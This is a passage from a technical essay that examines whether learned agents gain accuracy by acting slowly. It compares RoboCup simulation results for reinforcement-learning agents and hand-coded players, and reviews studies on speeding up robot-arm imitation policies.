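Tuning effort is a bigger difference. The learned agents practised only this task, with a reward designed for it, while Helios had years of development but no practice at this task. Hausknecht and Stone also tried two other ways of keeping the learned agents' commands within their allowed ranges, and dropped both after none of the four agents trained with them could reliably reach the ball.

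The simple hand-coded rule is a fairer comparison in this respect, because an automatic search set its two shooting thresholds. Hausknecht and colleagues don't say what the search was set to maximise. If speed was any part of it, a search for reliability alone might have produced a rule that shot from closer in and missed less often. That would be the natural hand-coded rule to compare with a slower agent.

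### Learned and hand-coded players in RoboCup now

Success on an empty goal still doesn't carry over to full matches. In the 2026 environment built by Qin and colleagues, QMIX scored on an empty goal in 95% of episodes. It chose among behaviours from Helios's code, and a rule made it shoot whenever that code detected a shooting chance. Qin and colleagues then trained whole teams for 30 million steps and played them at eleven a side against HELIOS-base, the open-source version of Helios. The two best methods lost by about 13 goals a game and scored five goals between them in 300 games. Teams that picked at random from the same actions lost by about 19 goals a game.

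Qin and colleagues switched off the noise in players' movements and kicks for these matches. That may have helped HELIOS-base, if noise makes it miss. More training might also narrow the gap.

*MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result. Its learned team won 66.8% of its three-a-side games against Helios and lost 29%. But the games took place in Li and colleagues' own simulator, where they had copied the official simulator's movement and kicking rules as well as they could. The learned team had trained there, while Helios's programmers had developed their players for the official simulator. The two studies also differ in team size and training method, so playing in a familiar simulator can't explain the whole contrast, but it is a reason to distrust either score as a general ranking.

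Successful teams of physical robots now tend to combine learned and hand-coded behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) describes the winner of the 2024 Challenge Shield, the second division of a league for small humanoid robots. The robots used four learned behaviours, and hand-written rules chose between them. Perception and basic movement came from the code of B-Human, a leading team from Bremen. The team won seven of its eight games, which is stronger evidence for the whole system than the laboratory tests are for its parts. In those tests, a robot scored in six of ten attempts with all four behaviours and in four of ten without the one for play near the goal, but ten attempts are too few to tell those rates apart.

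B-Human, which won every soccer event it entered in 2026, divided the work differently. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) report in *B-Human '26* that the robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning, while people specified the tactics, positions and passing. They credit their success partly to a learned walk that reaches two metres a second and to quick, accurate kicks. Learned skills can evidently be fast when their developers want speed.

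*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a similar mixture, in which hand-written match logic hands control to a learned policy when the ball is near and the space ahead is clear. Teams in the 2D league also mix methods. *Improving Dribbling, Passing, and Marking Actions in Soccer Simulation 2D Games* (2024) reports that the team CYRUS used reinforcement learning to improve its defensive decisions. Each component of these systems may be learned or hand-coded, and a match result doesn't show which.

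### Reading a claim that a learned agent wins

- Look for the number of test episodes. After a perfect score in n episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7/n, which is 3.7% for 100 episodes and 0.37% for 1,000.
- Count the training runs and find the median as well as the best. If the headline agent is the best of several, check whether the researchers tested it again on new episodes.
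- Find out what task the hand-coded program's authors had in mind, and whether the test leaves out something they had to allow for, such as opponents.
- Check that both agents had the same starting positions, information, noise and time limit, and note who built the simulator.
- Compare how much tuning each agent received for this particular task. A simple rule with a few well-chosen settings may be a tougher opponent than a famous champion.
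- Look for the time taken as well as the success rate, and check whether the average time includes failed attempts.

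## Whether the extra time causes the extra accuracy

Hausknecht and Stone attributed their agents' accuracy to the extra time the agents took, but didn't test this by making the same agents act faster. Later experiments on the same task come closer to testing it. The results with an empty goal suggest that most of the extra time was wasted, and that the learning algorithm had not found a faster way to play. There is better evidence that taking longer improves accuracy against a goalkeeper.

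### Three explanations for a slow agent

The first explanation, which Hausknecht and Stone give, is that the agent is more accurate because it takes more time. It would spend the extra steps on something that makes a goal more likely, such as carrying the ball closer before it shoots. If so, an agent that had to hurry would miss more often.

Training may also leave the agent's wasted steps in place simply because the delay doesn't lower its score. This would require a reward with almost no time pressure. Whether the 2015 reward had so little depends on its discount factor, which Hausknecht and Stone didn't state.

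Alternatively, the agent may be slow because training ended or got stuck before it found a faster policy that would earn more reward. In that case, the slowness reflects a lack of skill, and the accuracy has some other source.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | More time pressure in training | A better learning algorithm, same reward | Differences between training runs |
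|---|---|---|---|
| Time buys accuracy | Faster, with more misses | About the same pace | Slower agents miss less |
| Nothing selects against delay | Faster, with no more misses | Pace may go either way | Pace varies and accuracy doesn't follow it |
| The learner has not found the faster policy | Little change | Faster, with no more misses | Slower agents miss more |

More than one of these can be true of the same agent. It might waste twenty steps running badly and then spend ten useful ones lining up its shot. The last column is the weakest test because the agents it compares may differ in skill as well as pace.

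### How a slower attacker could miss less

The learned agents faced the same noise that Hausknecht and Stone blame for Helios's missed kicks. If they really missed less often, they must have played in a way that made the noise matter less.

Extra time would make scoring more reliable if the attacker used it to dribble closer before shooting. A shot aimed at the middle of the goal from one goal width away goes in unless its direction is off by more than about 27 degrees. The margin falls to 14 degrees from two goal widths and a little over 9 from three.

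But dribbling consists of kicks too, and the simulator adds noise to all of them. Suppose each touch has a 0.3% chance of sending the ball where the player can't recover it. Ten extra touches would then add about 3 percentage points of failure, which is most of the gap between Helios and the best learned agent. The rate is invented, but the example shows that a longer approach can lose goals as well as gain them. "Missed kicks" could refer to shots that go wide or to dribbles that lose the ball, and extra time helps prevent only the wide shots.

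Hausknecht and Stone did not measure how far from goal their agents were when they shot. They also didn't separate the steps an agent took to reach the ball from the steps it took afterwards. The split matters because time wasted on the way to the ball can hardly make the later shot more accurate.

The learned agents' dash power reached 98.8 out of a possible 100, so they could run at nearly full effort. They probably lost some of the time in other ways, such as running in a direction they weren't facing, turning too often or kicking the ball only a short way at a time.

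Comparing the two hand-coded players gives little evidence that taking longer improves accuracy on an empty goal. Helios takes 23 steps longer than the simple rule that Hausknecht and colleagues built from its behaviours, and scores only 0.6 percentage points more often, a difference that chance could easily produce. A researcher could also use the simple rule to test the mechanism without training an agent. The rule shoots only when the goal is nearer than a set distance, so the researcher could gradually shorten that distance and record both the misses and the steps.

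### The seven agents of 2015

Xiong and colleagues reprint the results for all seven of Hausknecht and Stone's agents:

| Agent | Goal percentage | Time to goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 | 100 | 108.0 |
| DDPG 2 | 99 | 107.1 |
| DDPG 3 | 98 | 104.8 |
| DDPG 4 | 96 | 112.3 |
| DDPG 5 | 94 | 119.1 |
| DDPG 6 | 84 | 113.2 |
| DDPG 7 | 80 | 118.2 |

The three most accurate agents are also the three fastest. If slower play made these agents more accurate, we would expect the slow ones to be near the top. The correlation between time to goal and goal percentage is about −0.7, where −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in accuracy as time increased and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

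With only seven points, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.95 to +0.15. The table is therefore weak evidence that slower agents miss more, and somewhat better evidence against a strong tendency for them to miss less.

Even a firm negative correlation between time and accuracy across agents wouldn't show that extra time doesn't help an individual agent. A well-trained agent may be both faster and more accurate than a badly trained one because it runs straighter and shoots better, yet both might shoot more accurately after a longer approach.

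All seven runs in the table settled between 104.8 and 119.1 steps, which is evidence against the idea that delay carried no penalty. If nothing in training favored one pace over another, we might expect some runs to settle at 80 steps and others at 200. The reward may have kept the runs in the narrower range, or the same algorithm may have got stuck in the same way each time.

### The same reward with a different learner

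Xiong and colleagues copied the 2015 reward formula but changed the algorithm. In their method, the parametrized deep Q-network (P-DQN), one network sets a power and direction for every command. A second network estimates the value of each command with those settings, and the agent carries out the command with the highest estimate. In Hausknecht and Stone's method, the actor produced its own score for each command, and the critic's input didn't identify the command the agent had carried out.

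Xiong and colleagues trained nine agents and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. The agents scored in 97.9% to 99.7% of episodes, with an average of 99.1%, and took 78.1 to 87.9 steps to score, with an average of about 80. The slowest was 17 steps faster than the fastest of the 2015 agents.

Their most accurate agents are the best comparison for the 2015 winner. Two of them scored 99.7% of the time in 78.1 steps. An agent with a true rate of 99.7% would get a perfect score in a 100-episode test about three times out of four, so the 2015 winner's perfect score is little evidence that it was more accurate. It took 30 steps longer than those two agents, so about 30 of the 36 steps that separated it from Helios were unnecessary for an accuracy of well over 99%.

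This fits the prediction that a better learner with the same reward will be faster and no less accurate. It doesn't quite rule out that the 2015 agents needed the extra time, since a clumsy dribbler may need more steps than a good one to make a shot safe. But then the agents would be slow because they were clumsy, and better training would fix both the clumsiness and the slowness.

Xiong and colleagues changed several other things as well, which makes it hard to say what produced the improvement:

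- They ran 24 copies of the game in parallel.
- They used *n-step returns*, which train the value estimate on the actual rewards of several steps in a row before falling back on an estimate of the rest. News of a goal then reaches the earlier steps sooner.
- They added a *dueling* layer, which estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each command adds to it. That may help when one wasted step changes the expected reward by only about 1%.
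- They left out the *tackle* command.
- Their network gave directions as points on a circle instead of as angles. On a scale from −180 to 180 degrees, the two ends are the same direction, so a player that wants to run or kick backwards has to pick between opposite extremes.

None of these changes adds time pressure to the reward, but Xiong and colleagues may also have used a lower γ than in 2015, which could explain some of the difference.

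The P-DQN agents scored about 3 percentage points more often than Helios, a gap too large for chance with 1,000 episodes on each side, and even the fastest of them took 6 steps longer. They were also about 30 steps slower than the simple hand-coded rule, which scored 95.6% of the time. The extra steps may well add some accuracy, but they may equally result from learning to run and kick from raw commands, and these results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

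### Thirty runs of each algorithm

Bester, James and Konidaris (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces*. They trained 30 agents with each algorithm, tested every agent for 1,000 episodes, and ran P-DQN without the dueling layer or the parallel workers.

The MP-DQN paper also identifies a flaw in P-DQN. P-DQN's value network receives the settings for all the commands at once, so changing the power of a kick can alter the estimated value of a turn. The agent may then pick the wrong command because of an irrelevant setting. MP-DQN, the paper's modified version, runs the value network once for each command and sets the other commands' inputs to zero. The paper also tests a separate network for each command.

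| Algorithm | Goal percentage | Time to goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 method | 87.5 ± 18.2 | 95 ± 7 |
| P-DQN | 88.3 ± 8.5 | 111 ± 11 |
| P-DQN with separate networks | 71.8 ± 13.1 | 99 ± 7 |
| MP-DQN | 91.3 ± 7.0 | 99 ± 12 |

The ± figures appear to be standard deviations, which describe how much the 30 runs differed from one another.

The first and last rows only weakly support the idea that taking longer improves accuracy. MP-DQN took 4 steps longer and scored 3.8 percentage points more often, but either difference could be due to chance. The runs varied so much that the difference in accuracy is only about as large as its standard error, and the difference in time is about one and a half times its standard error.

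Time to goal is evidently a poor guide to accuracy across the four learners. P-DQN took 16 steps longer than the 2015 method but scored at almost the same rate. The separate networks and MP-DQN took the same average time, yet their goal percentages differ by nearly 20 points.

P-DQN and MP-DQN are the most useful pair to compare, since they differ mainly in that MP-DQN corrects a flaw in how P-DQN's value network receives its inputs. The MP-DQN agents scored 12 steps faster, a difference of about four times the standard error. They also scored 3 percentage points more often, although that gain is less certain. Improving only the learner made the agents faster without making them less accurate, so the P-DQN agents were not using all of their time to aim.

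P-DQN also performed differently in the two studies, averaging 111 steps and 88% for Bester and colleagues but about 80 steps and 99% for Xiong and colleagues. Bester and colleagues suggest that the dueling layer and the parallel workers were major reasons for P-DQN's earlier success. If so, those additions improved both speed and accuracy.

Training time may matter too. Bester and colleagues trained for 30,000 episodes, 50% more than in 2015, and their agents using the 2015 method were about 17 steps faster than the original seven. Hausknecht and Stone's agents began to score only around the middle of their training, which left them about 10,000 episodes to learn to score faster.

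The faster agents were also less accurate, at 87.5% against an average of 93%, which could support the 2015 explanation. But accuracy varied so much between runs that the drop is only a little larger than its standard error. The wide spread also suggests that a few runs went badly wrong and pulled the average down.

Bester and colleagues warn that their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they trained for longer, used more agents and did not use parallel workers. They also rescaled the agents' outputs, which improved every algorithm they tried. Comparisons within their table are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. On two simpler tasks, they found that the 2015 method repeatedly settled too early on a poor policy. In one of these tasks, it scored against a goalkeeper in 0.6% of episodes, while MP-DQN scored in 78.9%. This makes it more plausible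 that the 2015 method also settled on a slow way of playing in front of an empty goal.

### Agents trained on goals alone

*Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that received a reward of 5 for a goal and nothing for anything else, so Hausknecht and Stone's phrase "rewarded only for scoring" is literally true of them.

These agents had a second policy that explored to help them find the goal, and it earned a separate reward whenever the result of an action was hard to predict. The ball is hard to predict at first, so this policy was rewarded for interacting with it and eventually kicked it into the goal. The agents also had a modified memory that tended to keep experiences that had led to a high return. Five training runs with both additions scored in 96.3% to 98.9% of 1,000 test episodes, averaging 97.8%. Without the modified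 memory, the average was 91.9%, and the worst run scored in 85.8% of episodes.

The agents reached 97.8% accuracy, higher than Helios's, without any reward for approaching the ball or moving it forward, so accurate play does not require shaping. But the results do not include times to goal. If the agents took 200 steps to score, that would support the view that agents with little incentive to score quickly will take longer, whereas 80 steps would be evidence against it.

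Even with the times, the cause would be hard to isolate, because the training method itself might train the agent to play faster. The memory discards an old experience with probability e^(−R), where R is the discounted return that followed it. If γ was 0.99, the first step of an episode that scores at step 72 has a return of about 2.4 and a 9% chance of being discarded each time it comes up for removal. For an episode that scores at step 108, the return is about 1.7 and the chance about 18%. The memory would therefore keep quick successes for longer.

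### Why a goalkeeper changes the picture

The 2016 benchmark by Hausknecht and colleagues also includes games with more players. SARSA's reward depended only on how an episode ended. Each cell below gives the goal percentage, then the time to goal in steps.

| Task | Simple hand-coded rule | Helios | SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty goal | 95.6%, 48.9 | 96.2%, 72.0 | 91.1%, 61.3 |
| One attacker against a goalkeeper | 64.7%, 68.7 | 73.8%, 79.1 | 88.9%, 85.3 |
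| One attacker against two opponents | 39.7%, 71.6 | 34.1%, 103.9 | 40.4%, 93.5 |
| Two attackers against a goalkeeper | 65.7%, 66.1 | 81.4%, 73.1 | 92.3%, 84.2 |
| Two against two | 46.7%, 73.7 | 60.0%, 87.9 | 62.8%, 93.8 |
| Three against three | 25.7%, 84.1 | 38.8%, 93.2 | 33.1%, 107.6 |

In both games against a lone goalkeeper, and in the two-against-two game, the slower player always scores more often. This pattern does not hold in the other three tasks. On the empty goal, SARSA is slower and less accurate than the simple rule. Against two opponents, Helios is the slowest and scores least. In the three-against-three game, SARSA is the slowest but Helios scores most.

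The comparison between SARSA and the simple rule deserves the most weight, because both chose among the same ready-made behaviours for running, dribbling and kicking. Against a lone goalkeeper, they could differ only in when they chose each one. SARSA took about 17 steps longer and scored 24 percentage points more often. A lone attacker that waits for the goalkeeper to leave a gap would produce this result. With an empty goal there is no gap to wait for, and SARSA took 12 steps longer but had a lower goal percentage.

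SARSA had one advantage besides waiting longer, because it took account of the distance to the nearest opponent, which the simple rule ignored. It may have scored more because it chose better moments, with the longer wait only a side effect.

Because time to goal leaves out failed episodes, SARSA could also look slower because it scores from difficult positions where the simple rule fails. If SARSA scored from every position where the simple rule did, and just as quickly, its additional goals would have to average about 130 steps to bring its overall time up to 85.3. That is long but quite possible from a difficult position. Comparing the two agents only on starting positions from which both score would test this explanation, but the published averages don't allow that comparison.

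SARSA's own history is another reason not to assume that an agent is more accurate because it takes longer. An earlier SARSA agent, which Hausknecht and Stone used as a baseline in 2015, scored on an empty goal 81% of the time in 70.7 steps, according to the figures that Xiong and colleagues reprint. The 2016 version scored 91.1% of the time in 61.3 steps. Whatever changed between the two versions made the agent both faster and more accurate.

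### Soccer robots that beat their scripts on speed

Learned players can also be faster than hand-coded ones. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a small humanoid robot at Google DeepMind to play one-on-one soccer and compared its movements with scripted ones available for the same robot. The learned policy walked at 0.57 metres a second, against 0.20 for the scripted walk, turned about four times as fast, and got up from the floor in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52.

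The reward explains at least part of this. It gave the robot 1,000 for scoring a goal and small amounts at every step for its forward speed and its speed towards the ball. Although the reward for forward speed was small, the robot did not learn the basic soccer skill at all when the researchers removed it. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast their robot with earlier ones trained specifically to run fast, and describe its speed as a result of pursuing a higher-level goal. That is only partly true, because they also rewarded forward speed directly.

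The discount also added time pressure. Haarnoja and colleagues set γ to 0.99, as Hausknecht and Stone did in their follow-up, but the robot acts 40 times a second and the simulated player only 10. Because the discount applies at every step, a one-second delay reduces the value of a goal by 33% for the robot and about 10% for the simulated player.

This robot doesn't contradict the idea that agents take longer than necessary when nothing selects against delay, because delay was selected against in its case. It also shows that speed can reduce reliability. During development, the robot often learned to lean forward as it walked, which made it faster but caused it to fall over outside the simulator, so the researchers added a reward for staying upright.

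The same drawback may appear in the turning test, where the learned policy fell in 3 of 13 trials and the scripted one in none of 10. If both were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still come from the learned policy about one time in six, so the difference is uncertain. Haarnoja and colleagues discarded the falls and repeated those trials, so their figure for turning speed, like time to goal, covers only successful trials.

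More recent work on humanoids still rarely measures both speed and success for each agent it compares. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, a learned policy reached and kicked a ball 1.5 metres away in about 1.5 seconds from any direction. A rule-based strategy from a RoboCup runner-up needed 2 seconds when the robot already faced the goal and about 5 when the goal was behind it. In separate tests, the learned policy scored about 80% to 90% of the time from the front part of the field. There is no matching figure for the rule-based strategy, so the two can't be compared on accuracy.

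One result in that study directly suggests that more time can help. The robot scored less often when the ball started very close to its feet, because it had too little time to locate the ball and adjust its steps. In another test, faster-rolling balls made the robot slower to kick and less likely to score. Slow attempts can therefore be less accurate on average because they happen in harder situations, even when a little more time would help in each one.

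*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) maps success rate, kick accuracy, ball speed and energy use across starting positions. These measures do not include time to goal, although a robot that conserves energy could easily be slow. On a real field, the paper's robot scored in 10 of 15 attempts.

### An experiment that would decide

The direct test is to train many agents with one algorithm and vary only the time pressure. None of the studies above includes this test for the empty-goal task, although it would take fairly little compute.

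A step penalty would be a cleaner way to vary the time pressure than changing γ, which also changes how far ahead the critic has to predict and can therefore affect how well the agent learns. The researchers could hold γ at 0.999 and subtract a fixed amount from the reward at every step. This amount would be zero in the first group of runs and rise across groups until the penalty for a 36-step delay equals a third of the reward for a goal. They would have to watch for agents that avoid the penalty by kicking the ball out of play to end the episode.

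How long the experiment would take depends largely on the algorithm. Goal percentages varied by about 7 points between Bester and colleagues' MP-DQN runs, so an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change with that learner would require nearly 50 runs at each penalty. Xiong and colleagues' agents varied by less than 1 point, so about seven runs at each penalty would be enough to detect a 1-point change. Ten runs at each of five penalties would take 50 hours at an hour of training per run, or 150 days with the 2015 setup, which took three days per run.

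Every agent should face the same 1,000 or more starting positions, with and without a goalkeeper. Besides the two usual measures, the researchers should record the steps before the first touch, the number of touches and the distance of the final shot. In Qin and colleagues' newer environment, they would also need to count simulator cycles, because one step can cover several cycles when play restarts.

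If a higher penalty makes the agents faster and they begin to miss, they were using the extra time to score. In that case, Hausknecht and Stone's critics and supporters could agree on the mechanism only if the shots also came from further out. If the agents speed up and keep scoring, they did not need the extra time. If the penalty hardly changes their pace but a better algorithm does, they were slow because they had not learned how to score more quickly.

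## What happens when a trained policy is sped up or slowed down

Running one trained policy at several speeds, with the same weights and starting positions, is a more direct test of what extra time does than comparing two agents. Any change in the policy's success rate must come from the new pace or from something that changes with it. A comparison between two agents can't isolate the effect of extra time, because agents that differ in pace usually differ in skill as well.

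Roboticists ran many such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly on arms that grasp, stack and pour, because the arms were too slow to be useful.

### Pace copied from demonstrators

Most of these robots learned by *imitation*. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. The robot is slow because the people it copies moved slowly, not because its reward ignores time, since this training uses no reward.

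Controlling a robot remotely is awkward even for experts. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators with over 100 hours of practice still couldn't move a robot's arms as fluently as their own. Operators can't see the scene from every side or feel what the gripper touches, and the equipment adds a delay. According to *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an operator working a widely used two-armed robot by remote control needs over 22 seconds to fit a velcro shoe onto a foot, and over 15 to cut some tape and attach it to a box. People can do either by hand in under 5 seconds.

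In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured where remote operators lose time. They trained a model to predict how fast people move along a given path, using recordings of remote-controlled robots and of people moving a gripper by hand. When they replaced the remote operators' pace with the handheld pace, the arm typically sped up by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases and 1.28 in between. Much of the operators' slowness was therefore due to hesitation around objects.

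Training only on the fastest recordings doesn't solve the problem. Moon and colleagues trained a cup-stacking policy on the shortest quarter of their 412 demonstrations, and it succeeded in only 9 of 30 attempts. Its successful attempts took 7.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 seconds for a policy trained on all the recordings. The policy probably learned the task badly from so few examples, and clumsy movements take extra time even when the demonstrations are fast.

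### How FreeSpeed changes the pace

*FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan et al., 2026) describes a way to change a trained policy's speed without retraining it. The method works on policies that predict a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*. The robot carries out the chunk, and the policy then predicts the next one from new camera images. In the main simulated tests, a chunk has 12 actions, each made up of a small hand movement and a gripper command. The robot carries out commands at a fixed rate, so it can finish sooner only by making fewer, larger movements.

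Suppose a user requests double speed. FreeSpeed then does three things with each chunk:

1. It resamples the chunk, which leaves 6 actions instead of 12.
2. It measures how sharply the predicted path turns. For each pair of neighbouring movements it calculates 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their directions. The largest value in the chunk is I, which is 0 for a straight path.
3. It multiplies the size of the remaining movements by f = 1 + 0.8e^(−50I).

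On a straight path f is 1.8, so six movements cover nearly the same distance as the original twelve. If the sharpest turn is 10 degrees, f falls to about 1.37. At 20 degrees it is about 1.04, so the hand moves at almost its original speed. To slow the robot down, FreeSpeed splits each action into smaller ones, and it also changes their size less where the path turns.

Turning is a useful signal because it tends to mark the delicate parts of a task. Hu and colleagues checked this in about 50 recorded demonstrations of each of five tasks and found that the turning measure peaked during grasping and placing. They attribute this partly to the operators, who hesitate at those moments and leave small turns in the recordings, which the policy learns to reproduce.

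They compared FreeSpeed with two simpler methods that treat every part of a task alike. *Summing* adds each skipped movement to one that the robot still makes. *Scaling* resamples the chunk and multiplies every movement by the requested speed. The two methods are identical when the robot slows down.

### Results at higher speeds

Hu and colleagues ran each method on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, with 50 attempts per task and the same starting positions for every method. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the pace the robot actually reached relative to the original.

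| Requested speed | Scaling | Summing | FreeSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74%, 0.33 | same as scaling | 90%, 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 84%, 0.57 | same as scaling | 90%, 0.63 |
| 1 (unchanged policy) | 89%, 1.00 | 89%, 1.00 | 89%, 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 73%, 1.24 | 80%, 1.28 | 90%, 1.22 |
| 2 | 46%, 1.44 | 61%, 1.48 | 89%, 1.35 |

At double speed, the simple methods' success rates fell by 28 and 43 percentage points. FreeSpeed's success rate didn't fall, and it was still about a third faster than the original policy. The policy was the same throughout, so a difference in skill can't explain these results.

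The realised pace includes only starting positions from which both the changed and the unchanged policy succeeded. It is a better measure than time to goal because a method can't look fast by failing from the hard positions.

None of the methods reached the requested double speed. A further test on three of the tasks suggests that pushing for more speed wouldn't have helped. Hu and colleagues still requested double speed but multiplied every movement in an attempt by the same constant. The unchanged policy succeeded 94% of the time on these tasks.

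| Multiplier | Success rate | Realised pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97% | 1.14 |
| 1.2 | 95% | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 92% | 1.37 |
| 1.6 | 76% | 1.37 |
| 1.8 | 68% | 1.42 |
| 2.0 | 42% | 1.38 |
| FreeSpeed (varies) | 95% | 1.38 |

Raising the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.0 lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points and saved almost no time. Larger movements probably led to fumbles that the robot then had to correct.

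A constant multiplier of 1.4 came close to matching FreeSpeed. With 150 attempts per setting, chance could easily produce the 3-point gap in success rate. FreeSpeed's clearer advantage is that nobody has to search for the right constant, which ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 across tasks.

The results on a real robot were similar. The robot put a peach on a plate, dropped a tennis ball into a can, stacked cubes and poured almonds, with 20 attempts per task at each speed. The unchanged policies succeeded in 93.8% of attempts, and FreeSpeed averaged 94.0% over six requested speeds from 0.2 to 4. At a requested speed of 2, FreeSpeed succeeded 97.5% of the time at 1.44 times the original pace. At 4, it succeeded 91.2% of the time at 1.75 times the original pace. Summing and scaling succeeded only 11% and 25% of the time at 4, and in one attempt with summing the robot threw the peach.

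Each speed had only 80 attempts, so a true loss of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Summing at a requested speed of 4 had the highest average pace on the real robot, 2.18, but that figure comes from almond pouring alone, the only one of the four tasks that summing completed at that speed.

### Why slowing down can reduce success

Simple slowing made the robots less successful, so extra time does not always make a policy more accurate. In simulation, success fell from 89% at the original speed to 84% at half speed and 74% at 0.3 times the original speed. On the real robot, it fell from 93.8% to 82.5% at half speed and 55% at 0.2 times the original speed.

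Hu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's input. In the ten simulated tasks, the policy bases each prediction on its eight latest observations, which include camera images and the positions of the arm's joints. When the robot moves at 0.3 of its usual speed, these observations cover far less movement than they did in the demonstrations. The policy was not trained on such sequences, so its next prediction is less reliable, and a poor prediction can move the arm into an even less familiar position. Running too fast causes the same problem because the observations are too far apart.

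For one task, placing a bowl in a tray, the researchers calculated how far the policy's inputs were from the most similar examples in its training data. At a requested speed of 0.3, the typical distance was 1.68 times what it was at the original pace with simple slowing, and 1.13 times with FreeSpeed. The policy succeeded 100% of the time at the original pace, 60% with simple slowing and 94% with FreeSpeed.

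These measurements support the explanation but don't prove it. A robot that has dropped the bowl also receives unfamiliar images, so some of the distance could be a result of failing.

There must also be another cause, because slowing can do harm even without a policy. In *TempoVLA*, Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded demonstrations in a simulator at different speeds, with the same total movement. They succeeded 97.6% of the time at the original pace, 83.0% at half speed and 67.5% at double speed. A recording doesn't react to camera images, so unfamiliar images can't explain the loss at half speed. The simulated arm and the objects it handled must have responded differently to a larger number of smaller commands.

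Time limits can also penalise slow robots. Moon and colleagues tested a policy on 120 simulated tasks, each with a deadline. Playing its actions at 1.9 times the original speed raised its success rate from 46.2% to 53.3%. They warn that speed alone can produce such a gain, because more attempts finish in time.

The averages conceal tasks on which slowing helped. These are two of Hu and colleagues' simulated tasks under simple scaling, with 50 attempts in each cell:

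| Requested speed | Red mug onto a plate | Bowl into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 74% |
| 1 | 64% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 72% |
| 2 | 4% | 28% |

The mug results look much like what Hausknecht and Stone's explanation predicts, with more time leading to fewer misses. FreeSpeed's slowed runs on the mug task also did better than the original, at 84% and 78%, so the improvement is probably real. On the drawer task, the robot did best at the pace of the demonstrations. Whether more time helps a policy evidently depends on the task, even among policies with the same design and the same kind of demonstrations.

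### Training for a different pace

The fall from 89% to 46% under scaling shows that a policy trained at one pace does badly at another. It doesn't show that these tasks need the original pace, since a policy that learns from faster examples can often keep its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues shortened the demonstrations and trained a new policy on them. To decide which frames to remove, they first trained an ordinary policy and sampled many predictions from it at each moment of each recording. They assumed that the task needed precision where the predictions agreed closely and allowed many different movements where the predictions varied widely, so they removed fewer frames from the precise parts.

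They tested this on eleven simulated tasks. One of their two types of policy averaged 70% success at the original pace. Running that policy at double speed gave 62% success at 1.7 times the original pace, while the retrained policy reached 74% at 2.1 times the original pace. These averages are calculated from the paper's per-task results, which don't match the higher averages it prints. *VOLT* (2026) also compares the two approaches, and its results favour speeding up the demonstrations over speeding up the finished policy.

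On a real robot, retraining sometimes improved accuracy as well. In a task where the robot had to put a pen in a cup, successes rose from 16 to 24 out of 30, while the average time fell from 19.5 to 8.3 seconds. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter attempt involves fewer decisions, so small errors have less chance to build up.

The conveyor-belt test shows that speed can determine whether a robot succeeds. The robot had to pick up a moving bag and scan it. When the belt ran twice as fast, the original policies succeeded in 2 and 7 of 30 attempts, and the faster ones in 16 and 27. A robot that is too slow fails at this task however precise it is, much as a slow attacker loses the ball to a defender.

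Jing and colleagues trained a single policy on demonstrations replayed at seven speeds and included the requested speed in its written instructions. Its success rate hardly changed over a wide range:

| Requested speed | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.0% | 296 |
| 0.75 | 96.3% | 201 |
| 1 | 96.9% | 153 |
| 1.25 | 97.4% | 129 |
| 1.5 | 97.3% | 112 |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 105 |
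| 2 | 89.4% | 97 |

Taking almost twice as long did not improve this policy's success rate, even though its training had included slow movement and Jing and colleagues extended the time limit for slow runs. Raising the speed from 1 to 1.5 removed more than a quarter of the steps without reducing success. A further increase to 2 removed another 15 steps but lowered success by 8 percentage points. Most of that loss came from one of the four groups of tasks, where success fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

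The robot's *controller*, the program that turns target positions into motor forces, can also limit its speed. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a stiffer controller that follows fast movements more closely. It also trained the policy to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations, instead of those the operator requested, and slowed the robot for complex movements. Over five simulated tasks, the original policy averaged 90% success. Playing its actions faster reduced this to 78% at 2.1 times the demonstrators' pace, while SAIL averaged 90% at 2.8 times their pace.

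SAIL is weaker evidence about pace alone, because it changes how the robot responds to commands as well as how fast it moves. Hu and colleagues point out that without the stiffer controller, SAIL ran slightly slower than the demonstrations and succeeded 19 percentage points less often than the original policy. Moon and colleagues found that the controller can matter a great deal even when the robot isn't sped up. The same policy, trained on demonstrations at their recorded pace, folded a towel in 4 of 30 attempts with a standard controller and in 29 of 30 with theirs.

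### Fast and slow parts of the same attempt

Most of these methods vary the speed within an attempt, because a robot can usually carry an object quickly but can't always grasp it quickly. In the cube-stacking attempts that Hu and colleagues illustrate, every failure happened when the robot was grasping or releasing the cube.

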